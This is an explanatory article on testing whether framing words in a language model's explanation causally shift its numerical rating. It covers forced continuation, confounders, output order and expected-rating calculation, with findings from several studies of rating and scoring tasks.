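# Whether framing words in a model's explanation influence its numerical rating, and how to test it

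## What it means for an explanation to influence a rating

Large language models now produce many numerical ratings. They grade summaries and essays, score the urgency of complaints, estimate risk in medical cases, and sometimes rate their own state. Users often ask for a short explanation as well, and the model gives both in one response. The explanation may sometimes be the reason for the number, as readers tend to assume, but the two can also agree without either having affected the other, and the response looks the same in both cases.

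Suppose a model is given a short trial report on a new drug and asked to explain the drug's risk, then rate it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (extreme). The model writes, "Six of the 200 patients developed liver injury, and two of them needed hospital care. This is a dangerous treatment. Risk: 4." The 4 is the rating, and the sentences before it are the explanation. "Dangerous" is a framing keyword, a word that presents facts as good or bad, or safe or unsafe, without adding a fact. Another writer could have described the same six injuries as "manageable". Would the model still have given a 4 if it had used that word instead?

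### How the number follows the words

A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. That token joins the text and the next step begins. By the time the model reaches the place for the digit, the text so far consists of the trial report, the instructions and the whole explanation, "dangerous" included. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes this out for a model's reasoning and its answer. With explanation and rating in their places, the formula is:

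P(explanation, rating | input) = P(explanation | input) × P(rating | input, explanation)

The factor P(explanation | input) is the product of each explanation token's probability given the input and the explanation tokens before it.

This equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two quantities, including unrelated ones, so it doesn't by itself show that the explanation influences the rating. We could equally write the product as P(rating | input) × P(explanation | input, rating). But if the model generates the explanation first, it computes the rating's probabilities with the explanation in its context, so the explanation can affect the rating. Whether it does depends on P(rating | input, explanation). If that factor stays the same whichever explanation we insert, the words have no effect on the rating.

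### Four ways the two could hang together

In the simplest causal structure, the explanation's wording affects the rating. For example, the model describes the injuries and calls the treatment "dangerous", and that word makes it more likely to then give a rating of 4 than if it had written "manageable".

The rating could instead influence the explanation. This is clearly possible when the response gives the rating first, since later words cannot change a rating already written (the next section covers output order). When the explanation comes first, the model has not yet written a rating, so the influence must come from an internal estimate of the rating, which the model then writes an explanation to fit.

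Alternatively, the input may influence both the explanation's wording and the rating. If a trial report describes six liver injuries, the model is likely to write "dangerous" and to give a rating of 4. The word and the rating then agree because both are based on the same report.

The last possibility is a mixture, in which the trial report mostly determines the rating and the word "dangerous" has a small additional effect. We should probably expect this by default from a system that computes every token from everything before it.

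When a model writes its explanation before its rating, "the number drives the text" differs little from "the input drives both." Any internal estimate the model forms from the trial report is an intermediate step through which the input affects both the words and the rating. If an experimenter changes the words without changing the estimate, the rating stays the same, as it would if there were no estimate.

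The closest published scheme comes from work on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes out before an answer. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's answer depends on its instruction, its working, or both. They corrupted the working while holding the instruction fixed, then held the working fixed and changed the instruction, for instance by planting a wrong answer in it ("I think the correct answer is ..."). They call the structure a causal chain if only the working affects the answer, a common cause if only the instruction does, a full connection if both do, and isolation if neither does. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed very different structures on different tasks. On school word problems, corrupting the working cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%. On adding long numbers, corrupting the working barely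 changed accuracy (78.2% to 76.4%), but a planted wrong answer reduced it to 22.8%. Bao and colleagues say the model is reasoning on the word problems but explaining on the addition, meaning that it writes its working to suit an answer it already leans towards.

Their four types do not match the four structures above one-to-one. They have no separate type for a number that drives the text, because the answer always comes last in their set-up, and they classify the model's prior leaning under common cause. For a rating, isolation (where the answer depends only on the question) would be another case of the input driving the number.

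*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, extended the tests to reasoning models, which developers train to produce extended reasoning before the visible response. It classified 30% of model-and-task pairs as causal chains for ordinary language models, compared with 63% for reasoning models. In 47% of the pairs for ordinary models, corrupting the working had no significant effect.

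These labels record whether a significance test detected an effect, not how large it was. GPT-4 lost almost five points of accuracy on 204 logic problems when the researchers corrupted its working, but this was labelled as no effect. The test did detect an effect when they biased the instruction given to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, although its accuracy on 500 additions fell by less than two points. Fu and colleagues also report effect sizes, which are more useful than the labels for studying ratings.

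### Coupling as a difference in mean rating

Call the original explanation e and the edited one e′. The coupling between explanation and rating is the change in the mean rating when e′ replaces e and the input stays fixed:

coupling(e → e′) = E[rating | input, do(e′)] − E[rating | input, do(e)]

E stands for the mean, and "do" is the usual notation for an intervention, which here means that the experimenter inserts the text instead of letting the model write it. "Output-channel coupling" is a working name for this quantity. The output channels are the two parts of the response that one can read separately.

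Suppose that after the original explanation the model gives probability 0.1 to a rating of 3, 0.7 to a 4 and 0.2 to a 5. The mean is 0.3 + 2.8 + 1.0 = 4.1. Replacing "dangerous" with "manageable", and keeping everything else the same, changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the mean to 3.7. The coupling for this edit is −0.4 scale points. The most likely rating is 4 both times, so someone who looked only at that rating would conclude that the word had no effect.

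Coupling is specific to a pair of texts, an input and a model. One can average it over many inputs, but an average near zero may hide shifts in opposite directions. The sign also matters. Fu and colleagues could set positive effects to zero because their interventions were meant only to harm accuracy. A rating has no such built-in direction, so if "manageable" raised the risk rating, that would be a finding rather than noise to discard.

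### Why a correlation cannot settle it

Ratings can be higher in responses that contain the word "dangerous" even if the word doesn't influence them. Suppose there are 100 trial reports, 50 on severe cases, which the model always rates 4, and 50 on mild ones, which it always rates 2. "Dangerous" appears in 45 of the severe explanations and 5 of the mild ones.

| | "Dangerous" present | "Dangerous" absent |
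|---|---|---|
| Severe cases (always rated 4) | 45 | 5 |
| Mild cases (always rated 2) | 5 | 45 |
| Mean rating | 3.8 | 2.2 |

The mean rating is (45 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 50 = 3.8 with the word and (5 × 4 + 45 × 2) / 50 = 2.2 without it. The gap is 1.6 points on a five-point scale, and the correlation is 0.8. But severe cases get a 4 and mild cases get a 2 whether or not the word appears, so the coupling is zero. The whole gap arises because severity makes the word more likely to appear in the explanation and, separately, raises the rating.

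The comparison can also hide a real effect. Suppose the word now raises the mean rating by 0.4 in both groups, and the model uses it slightly more often in mild cases (30 of 50) than in severe ones (20 of 50), perhaps as a caution. The mean with the word is (20 × 4.4 + 30 × 2.4) / 50 = 3.2, and the mean without it is (30 × 4 + 20 × 2) / 50, which is also 3.2.

In these examples, severity is known and takes only two values, so we can account for it by comparing severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild. Real inputs also differ in ways that nobody has listed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) faced this problem when studying models that grade other models' answers against a rubric. A probe that used only the rubric found an association between the rubric's text and the judge's decisions, but differences in difficulty between items could have produced it. The study therefore ran paired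 experiments, including one that kept each health conversation and its rubric fixed and reversed the candidate answer, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict flipped as expected in only 37.7% of 493 valid pairs. This experiment doesn't measure coupling, because it edited the answer being judged rather than the judge's explanation, but both kinds of edit are meant to rule out other differences between inputs as the cause.

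### What else could be moving the number

Severity in the 100 cases is a confounder, something that affects both the word and the rating and so makes them correlate. The three confounders to consider for a rating and its explanation are the input, hidden reasoning, and the other words of the explanation.

The input includes more than the facts of the case. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible data-submission task. With every tool call, they had to supply a free-text label for their state and a strain rating from 1 to 7. One tool was described as resetting the model's "processing state" but did nothing for the task. After a model used it, the strain rating fell by 1.17 points on average. In one instance, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" with a 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a 3. The tool's soothing description was in the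 input and could have produced both changes, so this example does not show that the mood word lowered the number. A tool with a neutral description did not lower Opus's rating. Across all calls, the share of positive labels rose only from 34.5% to 39.4%, which is not statistically significant. The ratings therefore changed much more clearly than the labels, at least when the labels are sorted only into positive, neutral and negative.

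In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) test input cues of this kind. Their judge model compares two summaries whose texts stay fixed while the label saying what sort of system wrote each one varies. The label is correct, swapped, absent, or replaced by an official-looking badge that carries no information. They treat the label as a possible cause of both the verdict and the explanation, and measure the change in each separately. They also measure how far the explanation shifts towards the label when the verdict stays the same. This check is useful to borrow because it identifies changes in wording that occur without a change in the decision.

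Hidden reasoning is text that a model generates before its visible response and that the user may not see. A reasoning model might generate a sentence there saying that the liver injuries look like a 4, then write the visible explanation and the digit to match. Both would then depend on text the reader never saw. To test whether hidden reasoning has an effect, Fu and colleagues replaced it with random content while holding the visible working fixed. The replacement made no significant difference for DeepSeek-R1 on any of six tasks, but it did for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, on four of the six.

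The remaining confounder is the other wording in the explanation. Explanations that contain "dangerous" also tend to contain "liver injury" and "hospital", and any of these could move the rating. Swapping the entire explanation for a milder one changes all of them together. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) shows that whole arguments can strongly affect ratings. Models rated the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions, and ratings mostly rose when the prompt included an argument in favour and dropped sharply when it included an argument against. But those arguments supplied reasons as well as tone, and they came from outside rather than from the rater's own response. It remains unclear how much of the movement a single loaded adjective could produce.

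### Forcing a text and sampling the same text

Experimenters measure coupling with forced continuation. They give the model a fixed, possibly edited, beginning of its own response and let it generate the rest. One concern is that the model did not choose an inserted word such as "manageable", so its rating afterwards may not be evidence about ratings that follow words it did choose.

For a model without hidden reasoning, this worry is mostly misplaced. The probabilities for the digit depend on the preceding tokens and on nothing else. The model keeps no separate record of which tokens it sampled and which ones somebody typed in; its internal activations at each earlier position come from the same tokens by the same computation. If the entire preceding context is identical, token for token, then forcing an explanation and sampling that very explanation give the same distribution over ratings:

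P(rating | input, do(e)) = P(rating | input, e)

The equality holds only when the context is exactly the same. Adding a system instruction, using a different marker for where the response begins, or dividing the same letters into different tokens changes the context and breaks the equality.

Forcing the text lets the experimenter change one word in an explanation and keep the words around it the same. Without forcing, the experimenter could fix the trial report, sample a thousand explanations, and compare the ratings that follow "dangerous" with the rest. This would avoid the problem in the 100 cases, where the comparison mixed different inputs, but the explanations would still differ in many words besides "dangerous", and those words could also affect the rating.

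Hidden reasoning can break the equality even within a single input. Suppose the model reads the drug report and drafts a hidden note that says either "high risk" or "moderate risk", each half the time. After the "high risk" note, it writes "dangerous" in 90% of its explanations and always rates the drug 4. After the "moderate risk" note, it writes "dangerous" in 10% and always rates the drug 2. The word itself has no effect on the rating. But 90% of the responses that contain "dangerous" follow the "high risk" note, so their mean rating is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, while the responses without the word average 2.2. These averages match those from the 100 cases, but here every response is to the same report.

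The result is different if the experimenter lets the model draft a fresh note and then forces the visible explanation. Half the notes are "high risk" regardless of the forced text, so the mean is 3.0 with or without "dangerous", whereas sampling gave 3.8 for the same visible words. The results differ because an explanation the model wrote itself carries information about the hidden note that preceded it, while a forced explanation does not. Recording the note and holding it fixed along with the input makes the forced and sampled results equal again, because the whole context is then identical, but this requires access to the note. Skipping the hidden reasoning does not help, because it creates another context in which the model may rate differently.

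### Reading explanations without changing them

Many claims about why models give particular ratings are based on reading their explanations. A careful example is *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, by Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026). They gave nine models and a group of people ambiguous stories and asked how connected two events were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal). In one story, emails between a boss and a coworker increase sharply the day before the boss denies the narrator a promotion. The models averaged 5.37 and the humans 4.34.

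To describe how models arrive at such choices and ratings, the researchers labelled explanations by hand by their pattern of reasoning. One label marks explanations that treat closeness in time as evidence of a cause. Its share was 23.9% for a small DeepSeek model, 29.5% for Gemma and 33.3% for Llama. The models' mean ratings rise in the same order, at 4.14, 5.12 and 5.94, but this match alone does not show that talk of timing pushes the ratings up.

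Mai and colleagues did not edit any explanations, though, and the three models differ in many other ways. Some of the labels also nearly restate the rating. The sample text for "very high matching" is a response that would rate the connection a 7 and says little else, so that label is bound to go with high ratings. Mai and colleagues did change the inputs. When they changed the stories so that the timing counted against a connection, GPT-4o's mean rating fell from 5.89 to 2.60. When they told the three smaller models to outline alternative explanations and avoid overconfidence, the ratings dropped by 17% to 26%. But this instruction affects both the explanation and the rating, so the drop doesn't show whether the more careful explanation helped lower the rating.

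### Faithful and plausible

Reading explanations feels more informative than it is, partly because a good explanation is convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. In their example, a system has an add-on component that learns to write explanations from human-written ones. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to decide whether somebody is likely to reoffend.

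On their account, then, asking people whether an explanation is good cannot test its faithfulness, because they can only report whether it convinces them. If they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. A doctor who reads the drug response and agrees with the word "dangerous" confirms that it suits six liver injuries, but this doesn't show whether the word influenced the rating.

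Coupling does not directly measure faithfulness, and researchers disagree about whether a faithful explanation should influence the answer. Tapwal and colleagues call an explanation faithful when, given the evidence, adding the explanation does not change the probabilities of the verdict. Bao and colleagues' ideal is a causal chain in which the written reasoning fully determines the answer. A drug rating with zero coupling would meet the first standard but not the second.

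Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at three-digit multiplication fell from 81.6% to 4% when Fu and colleagues corrupted its working, so the model evidently relies on its working for that task, and an answer that ignored it would be suspect. But a model can derive a risk rating directly from the trial report, so an explanation that correctly names the liver injuries as the reason could be faithful without affecting the rating. A framing word is a problem under both standards. If "dangerous" by itself adds 0.4 to the rating, part of the rating comes from that word, but the response attributes all of it to the six injured patients.

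Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because nearly any explanation method has a counter-example. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and over which inputs. Following this approach, a researcher would report a coupling of 0.4 on severe cases and 0.05 on mild ones, rather than only that the explanation influences the rating.

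## Choosing the output order and reading the number

A word can affect only the tokens that come after it. If a model rates a drug's risk before calling the drug "dangerous", that word can't have influenced the rating, even if the two agree. The output order therefore determines which influences are possible, and the way the experimenter reads the rating determines how small an influence they can detect.

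### What each format permits

The table lists the influences that each format permits in a model without hidden reasoning.

| Format | Can the explanation affect the rating? | Can the written rating affect the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | No explanation | No explanation |
| Rating-first | No | Yes |
| Explanation-first | Yes | No |
| Structured fields | Only if the explanation's field comes first | Only if the rating's field comes first |
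| Separate calls | Only if someone pastes it into the rating call | Only if someone pastes it into the explanation call |

Asking only for a rating shows how the model scores the input when it writes no reasons, which gives a baseline for the other output formats. For example, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, asked GPT-4 to score the truth of political statements from 0 to 100 and told it not to explain.

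When a model gives its rating before its explanation, the explanation may be written to suit the rating but cannot have caused it. A reasoning model, however, produces hidden reasoning before both, and the reader may never see it. Its rating-first response is in effect explanation-first, because the hidden reasoning may include a draft of the explanation, which might have caused the rating.

Even without hidden reasoning, a rating given before an explanation can differ from a rating given alone, because the prompt also includes a request for an explanation. Comparing these two formats measures the effect of that request. The effect of the written explanation is better measured by comparing rating-first with explanation-first, keeping the instructions otherwise the same, though this is still an approximation.

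If a response contains several ratings, putting each rating before its explanation protects only the first, because the model writes later ratings with earlier explanations already in the context. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) trained a small model to grade essays on traits such as content and organisation, giving a score and then a one-sentence reason for each. When the model wrote a separate sequence for each trait, its agreement with human markers averaged 0.711, on a measure where 1 is perfect. When it wrote all the scores and reasons in one sequence, agreement fell to 0.454 in a trial on one split of the data. Do and colleagues suggest that the model became unstable and lost track of the essay over the longer output. Earlier reasons may also have distorted later scores, but the trial cannot separate these causes.

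Structured output makes the order easy to overlook. Programs often request a JSON object, a piece of text with named fields such as "score" and "reasons". The program that reads the object usually ignores the order of the fields, but the model generates them one after another. A programmer who moves "reasons" below "score" for tidiness removes any effect the reasons could have had on the score. Other fields that come before the score can also affect it. One prompt in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026), a test of rating scales, asks for a score on each of several dimensions and then a final score. By the time the model writes the final score, its context contains all the earlier ones. A field such as "main concern" would likewise act as a short explanation if it came before the rating. Saving the raw response is useful because the parsed object may not preserve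 the order.

The experimenter can ask for the rating and the explanation in separate calls. If neither prompt contains the other call's output, any agreement between the two must come from the shared input and the model's general habits. Pasting one call's output into the other prompt then lets the first output influence the second, but not the reverse. Do and colleagues used the score-to-explanation direction when they gave Llama 3.1 70B human markers' scores and asked it for reasons. Llama's own scores agreed poorly with the markers' (0.401). But in an automated evaluation with GPT-4, the reasons Llama wrote for the markers' scores did better on coherence, accuracy, completeness and specificity than those it wrote with its own scores. So the model could write good-sounding reasons for scores it often would not have given.

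Pasting an explanation into the rating call lets it influence the rating, but the model then reads the explanation as part of the user's message. Forced continuation keeps the explanation in the model's own response, so it is better for measuring coupling.

### Computing the expected rating

The mean in the definition of coupling is an expected rating, which weights each scale point r by the probability p(r) that the model gives it:

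expected rating = Σ r × p(r)

Suppose that after one explanation the model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The expected rating is 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.20 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 3.00. After an edited explanation, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15, and the expected rating is 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.05 + 1.20 + 0.75 = 3.35. The expected rating rises by 0.35 points, but the most likely rating is 3 in both cases.

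In practice, the model also gives some probability to tokens that are not ratings, such as a line break or the word "The". Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, handle this by dividing each rating's probability by the sum over the K most probable ratings:

w(r) = p(r) / Σ p(j), summed over those K ratings

They then use these weights in place of p(r). K should cover the whole scale where possible. If an interface returned only the two most likely ratings in the second example, the result would be (3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.30) / 0.65 = 3.46 instead of 3.35. It also helps to report how much probability fell outside the scale, since an expected rating computed from 5% of the total probability is weak evidence of what the model would normally write.

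On a scale from 1 to 10, some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" as the first token covers both the lowest rating and the highest. To separate them, the experimenter must also read the probability of the token that follows. A scale from 1 to 5 avoids this problem.

An expected rating also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but the model may not use the scale that way. Publishing the whole distribution alongside the mean lets readers see which ratings became more or less likely.

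For explanation-first output, the ratings vary for two reasons. The model may write different explanations of the same report, and it may give different digits after the same explanation. The overall mean combines both:

E[rating | input] = Σ P(e | input) × Σ r × P(r | input, e)

The outer sum runs over explanations e and the inner one over ratings r. For any one explanation, the experimenter can compute the inner sum exactly from the token probabilities. There are too many explanations to compute the outer sum, so the experimenter has to sample some, take the expected rating after each and average the results.

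The inner sum may vary very little. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, studied models that predict whether shoppers will respond to an offer. For one model, which they trained to write a rationale before answering, 87% of the probabilities of "yes" after the rationale were below 0.02 or above 0.98. If ratings behave the same way, the expected rating after an explanation will usually be close to a whole number, and changing one word may hardly move it. It then makes sense to report the log-odds as well, which are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). On that scale, a move from 0.98 to 0.99 is about as large as a move from 0.50 to 0.67.

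### When the interface hides the probabilities

Some commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities. Kraisingkorn and colleagues could obtain neither these nor control over the sampling temperature from GPT-5.5. The usual substitute is to sample many responses and average the digits, but small effects then require a lot of sampling. The two distributions in the example have variances of 1.20 and 1.13. For an 80% chance of detecting the 0.35 shift at the 5% significance level, the number of responses needed for each version is

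n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.20 + 1.13) / 0.35² ≈ 149

With ten responses each, the standard error of the difference is 0.48, larger than the shift. Ten may be enough if the effect is large or the experimenter averages over many inputs. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) queried 20 models ten times in each condition of a study of risky choices, and found that using 50 repetitions made little qualitative difference.

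If the interface allows it, the temperature should be 1, because sampled digits then appear about as often as the model's probabilities imply. At temperature 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs reveal little about the rest of the distribution. Pelrine and colleagues collected their 0-to-100 truth scores ten times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a statement's scores averaged 2.2 points at temperature 0, 5.3 at 0.5 and 7.7 at 1. But even at temperature 0, the scores of five statements varied by more than 50 points between runs, so a single run at that setting may not be repeatable.

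Another option is to ask the model to state a probability in its output. Kraisingkorn and colleagues tried this on a coupon task in which 19.9% of customers redeemed the offer. One model's token probabilities implied an average chance of 75.9%, while the probabilities it stated averaged 22.2%. The stated figure is clearly better as a forecast. But it is a separate number that the model generates, with its own distribution, so it doesn't measure the coupling between a word and a 1-to-5 rating. An experimenter who wants to measure that coupling should sample 1-to-5 ratings.

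### How far the scale moves the score

The wording of the scale can shift a rating as much as a fairly large coupling would. Jo and colleagues had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed whole numbers or decimals, and included or excluded negative values. The researchers converted each raw score r on a scale from a to b into (r − a) / (b − a), which lies between 0 and 1, and then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one respect.

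Changing one feature of the scale moved the converted scores by about 0.10 on average, which is 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It also moved about 20% of the texts into a different third of the range, such as from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". A detailed scoring rubric did not reduce these shifts, but more reasoning effort could in the open models.

Not all of this reflects a changed judgement. A whole-number scale with three points can express only 0, 0.5 and 1, so a text that scored 0.30 on a finer scale must move by at least 0.20. The researchers also averaged absolute differences, which count random variation between runs as movement. Still, the figures show that a rating on one scale is a poor baseline for a rating on another. An experimenter should use the same scale before and after an edit, then repeat the comparison on a second scale to see whether the effect persists.

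Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, particularly to whether the scale had negative values. Toxicity runs from absent to severe, whereas sentiment and political leaning run between two opposites. Drug risk also runs from absent to severe, so a scale from −2 to +2 would be a strange choice for it, since a negative risk has no clear meaning.

### Whether writing the reasons first moves the rating

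An early test of output order used conversations between simulated characters. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, put them into 25 sets, each with problems such as repetition or contradiction, and asked four GPT models for a score from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). They requested the score alone, the score followed by reasons, or the reasons followed by the score, and ran each version ten times. These are some of the mean scores:

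| Model | Score alone | Score first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (0613) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The row for GPT-3.5 (1106) comes from a prompt that gave an example of the JSON output, and the other rows come from a prompt that described the fields.

For GPT-4 (0613), asking for reasons after the score raised the score by only 0.13 points, but moving the reasons before the score raised it by another 2.08. Chen and colleagues observed that the reasons were similar in both orders, so someone who read only the reasons would not expect the scores to differ by two points. For the later GPT-4 version, asking for reasons raised the score by 0.95, and moving them before the score lowered it by 0.15. These models are now old, and the results matter mainly because they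 show that order can have a large effect in one version of a model and almost none in the next.

The wording of the prompt may explain the increase. The field description told the model to "point out the issues and your reasons for the rating", and special rules told it to give the number of issues more weight than their impact. A model that has just listed four faults has them in its context when it applies this rule. In a test on one set of dialogues, removing the special rules lowered most scores and reduced the differences between formats. The number of faults listed may have raised the score, with no contribution from words such as "severe".

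A more recent experiment controls better for chance differences. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* by Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), three open-weight models answered a housing survey in the role of residents with a given party and type of housing. The models rated their support for an affordable-housing project, and said how they would vote on it, at two distances from home: an eighth of a mile and two miles. Each answer was on a four-point scale. The researchers ran 90 matched prompts in each of three formats (choice only, choice then explanation, explanation then choice). For each model, this gave 360 comparisons between each explanation format and the choice-only answers.

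| Model | Answers that differ, choice first | Answers that differ, explanation first | Mean change in score, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.356 |

The choice-first column can serve as a baseline. Its answers came from separate runs with random sampling and a slightly different instruction, so some would differ from the choice-only answers even if the written reasons had no effect. Gemma's jump from 1.4% to 35.3% is hard to attribute to sampling or the change in instruction. The evidence for Phi-4 is much weaker, because about a fifth of its answers already differed in the choice-first format.

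Putting the explanation first made 15.3% of Phi-4's answers less supportive and 14.4% more supportive. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its mean barely moved.

### Whether it makes the rating more accurate

A rating can change without becoming more or less accurate, so accuracy needs a separate test against an outside standard. Early results slightly favoured putting the explanation first. Pelrine and colleagues compared GPT-4's truth scores with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, and accuracy was 62.9% when the model scored first and 64.9% when it explained first. With 1,267 statements, that gap is about one standard error if we treat the two runs as independent. The prompts also differed in wording, since only the explain-first version required "a thorough analysis". It produced 314,000 tokens of output, compared with 118,000 for the score-first version.

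Jia and colleagues found a clearer advantage with Falcon-7b-instruct, a small model that rated dialogues for user satisfaction. The rank correlation between its ratings and human ones was 0.10 with the rating first and 0.23 with the analysis first. But the analysis-first prompt also included instructions to consider the user's goal, the user's feedback and the system's responses, which may have helped regardless of the order. Jia and colleagues also noticed that rating-first scores did not always match the reasons that followed, while analysis-first scores did. This is consistent with the analysis influencing the score, but the more detailed prompt could also explain it.

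Essay scoring gave the opposite result. Do and colleagues trained two versions of T5-large (770 million parameters) on the reasons that Llama had written for human markers' scores, one to write the score first and the other to write the reason first. The score-first version agreed more closely with the markers. Its quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.711 against 0.682 averaged over traits, and 0.729 against 0.706 averaged over essay topics.

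Do and colleagues suggest that writing the score first ties the reason to a definite decision, and that reasons written before the score vary more, which makes the scores vary too. The training data may also have contributed. Llama had the correct score when it wrote each reason in the training set, so those reasons contained reliable clues to the score. The reason-first model could learn to infer the score from those clues, but in use it had to rely on reasons it had written itself without the correct score, and any mistakes in them could affect its rating.

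The score-first model also beat a version trained without reasons, which reached only 0.664 by trait. At test time, the model's explanation could not have influenced its score, because the model wrote the score first. The gain must therefore have come from learning to write reasons during training. This means that training a model to explain its ratings can improve them even when no rating depends on the explanation that follows it.

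### Scored and generated answers in the same model

Kraisingkorn and colleagues ran the most detailed of these comparisons, on models that predict whether a customer will act on an offer, based on their purchase history. In the scored format, the researchers instruct the model to answer YES or NO, then record the probability of YES at the first token, divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. In the generated format, the model first writes two to four sentences of reasoning in the customer's voice. The researchers then add the same YES-or-NO instruction and measure the probability of YES in the same way. Both formats use the same checkpoint (the saved version of the trained model) and the same facts in the prompt.

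The researchers judged the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen customer who acted than to one who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The scored format ranked customers better in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The table shows its advantage in AUC points (hundredths) for the 11 combinations that used the researchers' own open models on three of the tasks.

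| Training of the model | Grocery coupon | Online voucher | US grocery campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | −2.2 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Many customer tasks, answer only | +1.5 | +8.4 | not run |
| Simulated customers | +9.5 | +14.5 | not run |
| The target task, answer only | not run | not run | +3.0 |
| Reasons before the answer | +13.7 | +12.5 | +9.3 |

In another case, about customers' reactions when a shop stopped selling a product, the generated format put all 380 customers in the same category. Reading the scored probability from the same model gave an AUC of 0.766. The last comparison used GPT-5.5 on the US grocery campaign. Its interface hides the probabilities, so the researchers compared stating a number before the prose with stating it after. The AUC was 0.824 with the number first and 0.810 with the prose first. Hidden reasoning could precede both, which may be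 why the visible order made so little difference.

A sign test on 12 of 13 gives p ≈ 0.003, but it treats the comparisons as independent even though several share a model or a set of customers. The size of the gaps is better evidence. On the US campaign, the 95% intervals for all three open models and GPT-5.5 exclude zero.

Kraisingkorn and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with training on the task and with differences between the training format and the format in use. The table only partly supports this. Models trained to give reasons first have large gaps throughout, which is surprising because the generated format resembles their training. But the model trained on many tasks lost only 1.5 points on coupons and 8.4 on vouchers, so the task also matters a good deal.

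A separate experiment on vouchers changed only whether the decision came before or after the reasoning. AUC was 0.736 with the decision first and 0.649 with the reasoning first, which is 8.7 points lower. On the full set of voucher customers, the strongest model's AUC fell from 0.841 to 0.775 when the reasoning came first.

Inserting an empty or neutral block of reasoning left AUC at about 0.745, compared with 0.748 without one, so most of the loss must come from the content of the model's own rationale rather than from having text or reasoning markers in that position. Sampling three rationales and combining the answers recovered only 28% of the loss, so an occasional badly chosen rationale does not explain most of it.

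The likely problem is that the rationales often leave out the best evidence. In the coupon task, the strongest predictor is how often the customer has redeemed coupons before. The rank correlation between this rate and the predictions of the model trained to give reasons first was 0.72 in the scored format and 0.31 after a written rationale. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned the rate. Many instead gave a plausible story about a price-conscious shopper, and the three most common openings accounted for 19% of rationales. On the US campaign, the model trained on the target task kept citing the main predictor, the campaign's track record. The correlation between that predictor and the model's predictions barely changed (0.74 to 0.72), and the model lost only 3.0 points of AUC.

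The fall from 0.72 to 0.31 comes from one model on one task, and Kraisingkorn and colleagues present its link with neglected evidence as a correlation. They did not add the missing rate to a rationale and check whether the ranking recovered. All their tasks have yes-or-no outcomes in retail, so the fall may differ in size for a 1-to-5 rating of a drug.

AUC could also miss an effect of a framing word. If "dangerous" added 0.4 to the risk rating of every drug, the order of the drugs would stay the same and so would AUC. Detecting such an effect requires comparing the ratings themselves as well as their accuracy.

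### Why order does not identify the words

If the rating changes when the model writes its explanation first, and the instructions otherwise match, we can conclude that writing the explanation affects the rating. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "dangerous", because the explanation also mentions the liver injuries. Mentioning the injuries could by itself raise the rating by drawing attention to facts that a direct answer gave less weight. A stock phrase could affect the rating because the model saw it next to certain answers in training. The explanation might also leave out a reassuring fact, as the coupon rationales left out past redemptions.

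The housing survey shows how hard it is to guess from the text which words changed the score. When the explanation came first, references to distance became more common by 34 percentage points for Phi-4, 32 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. Phi-4 had the largest increase but almost no change in its mean score, while Gemma had the smallest increase and the largest drop in score. Three models are too few to rule out that writing about a nearby housing project lowers support for it, and Cai and colleagues do not claim that the content of the explanations caused the changes.

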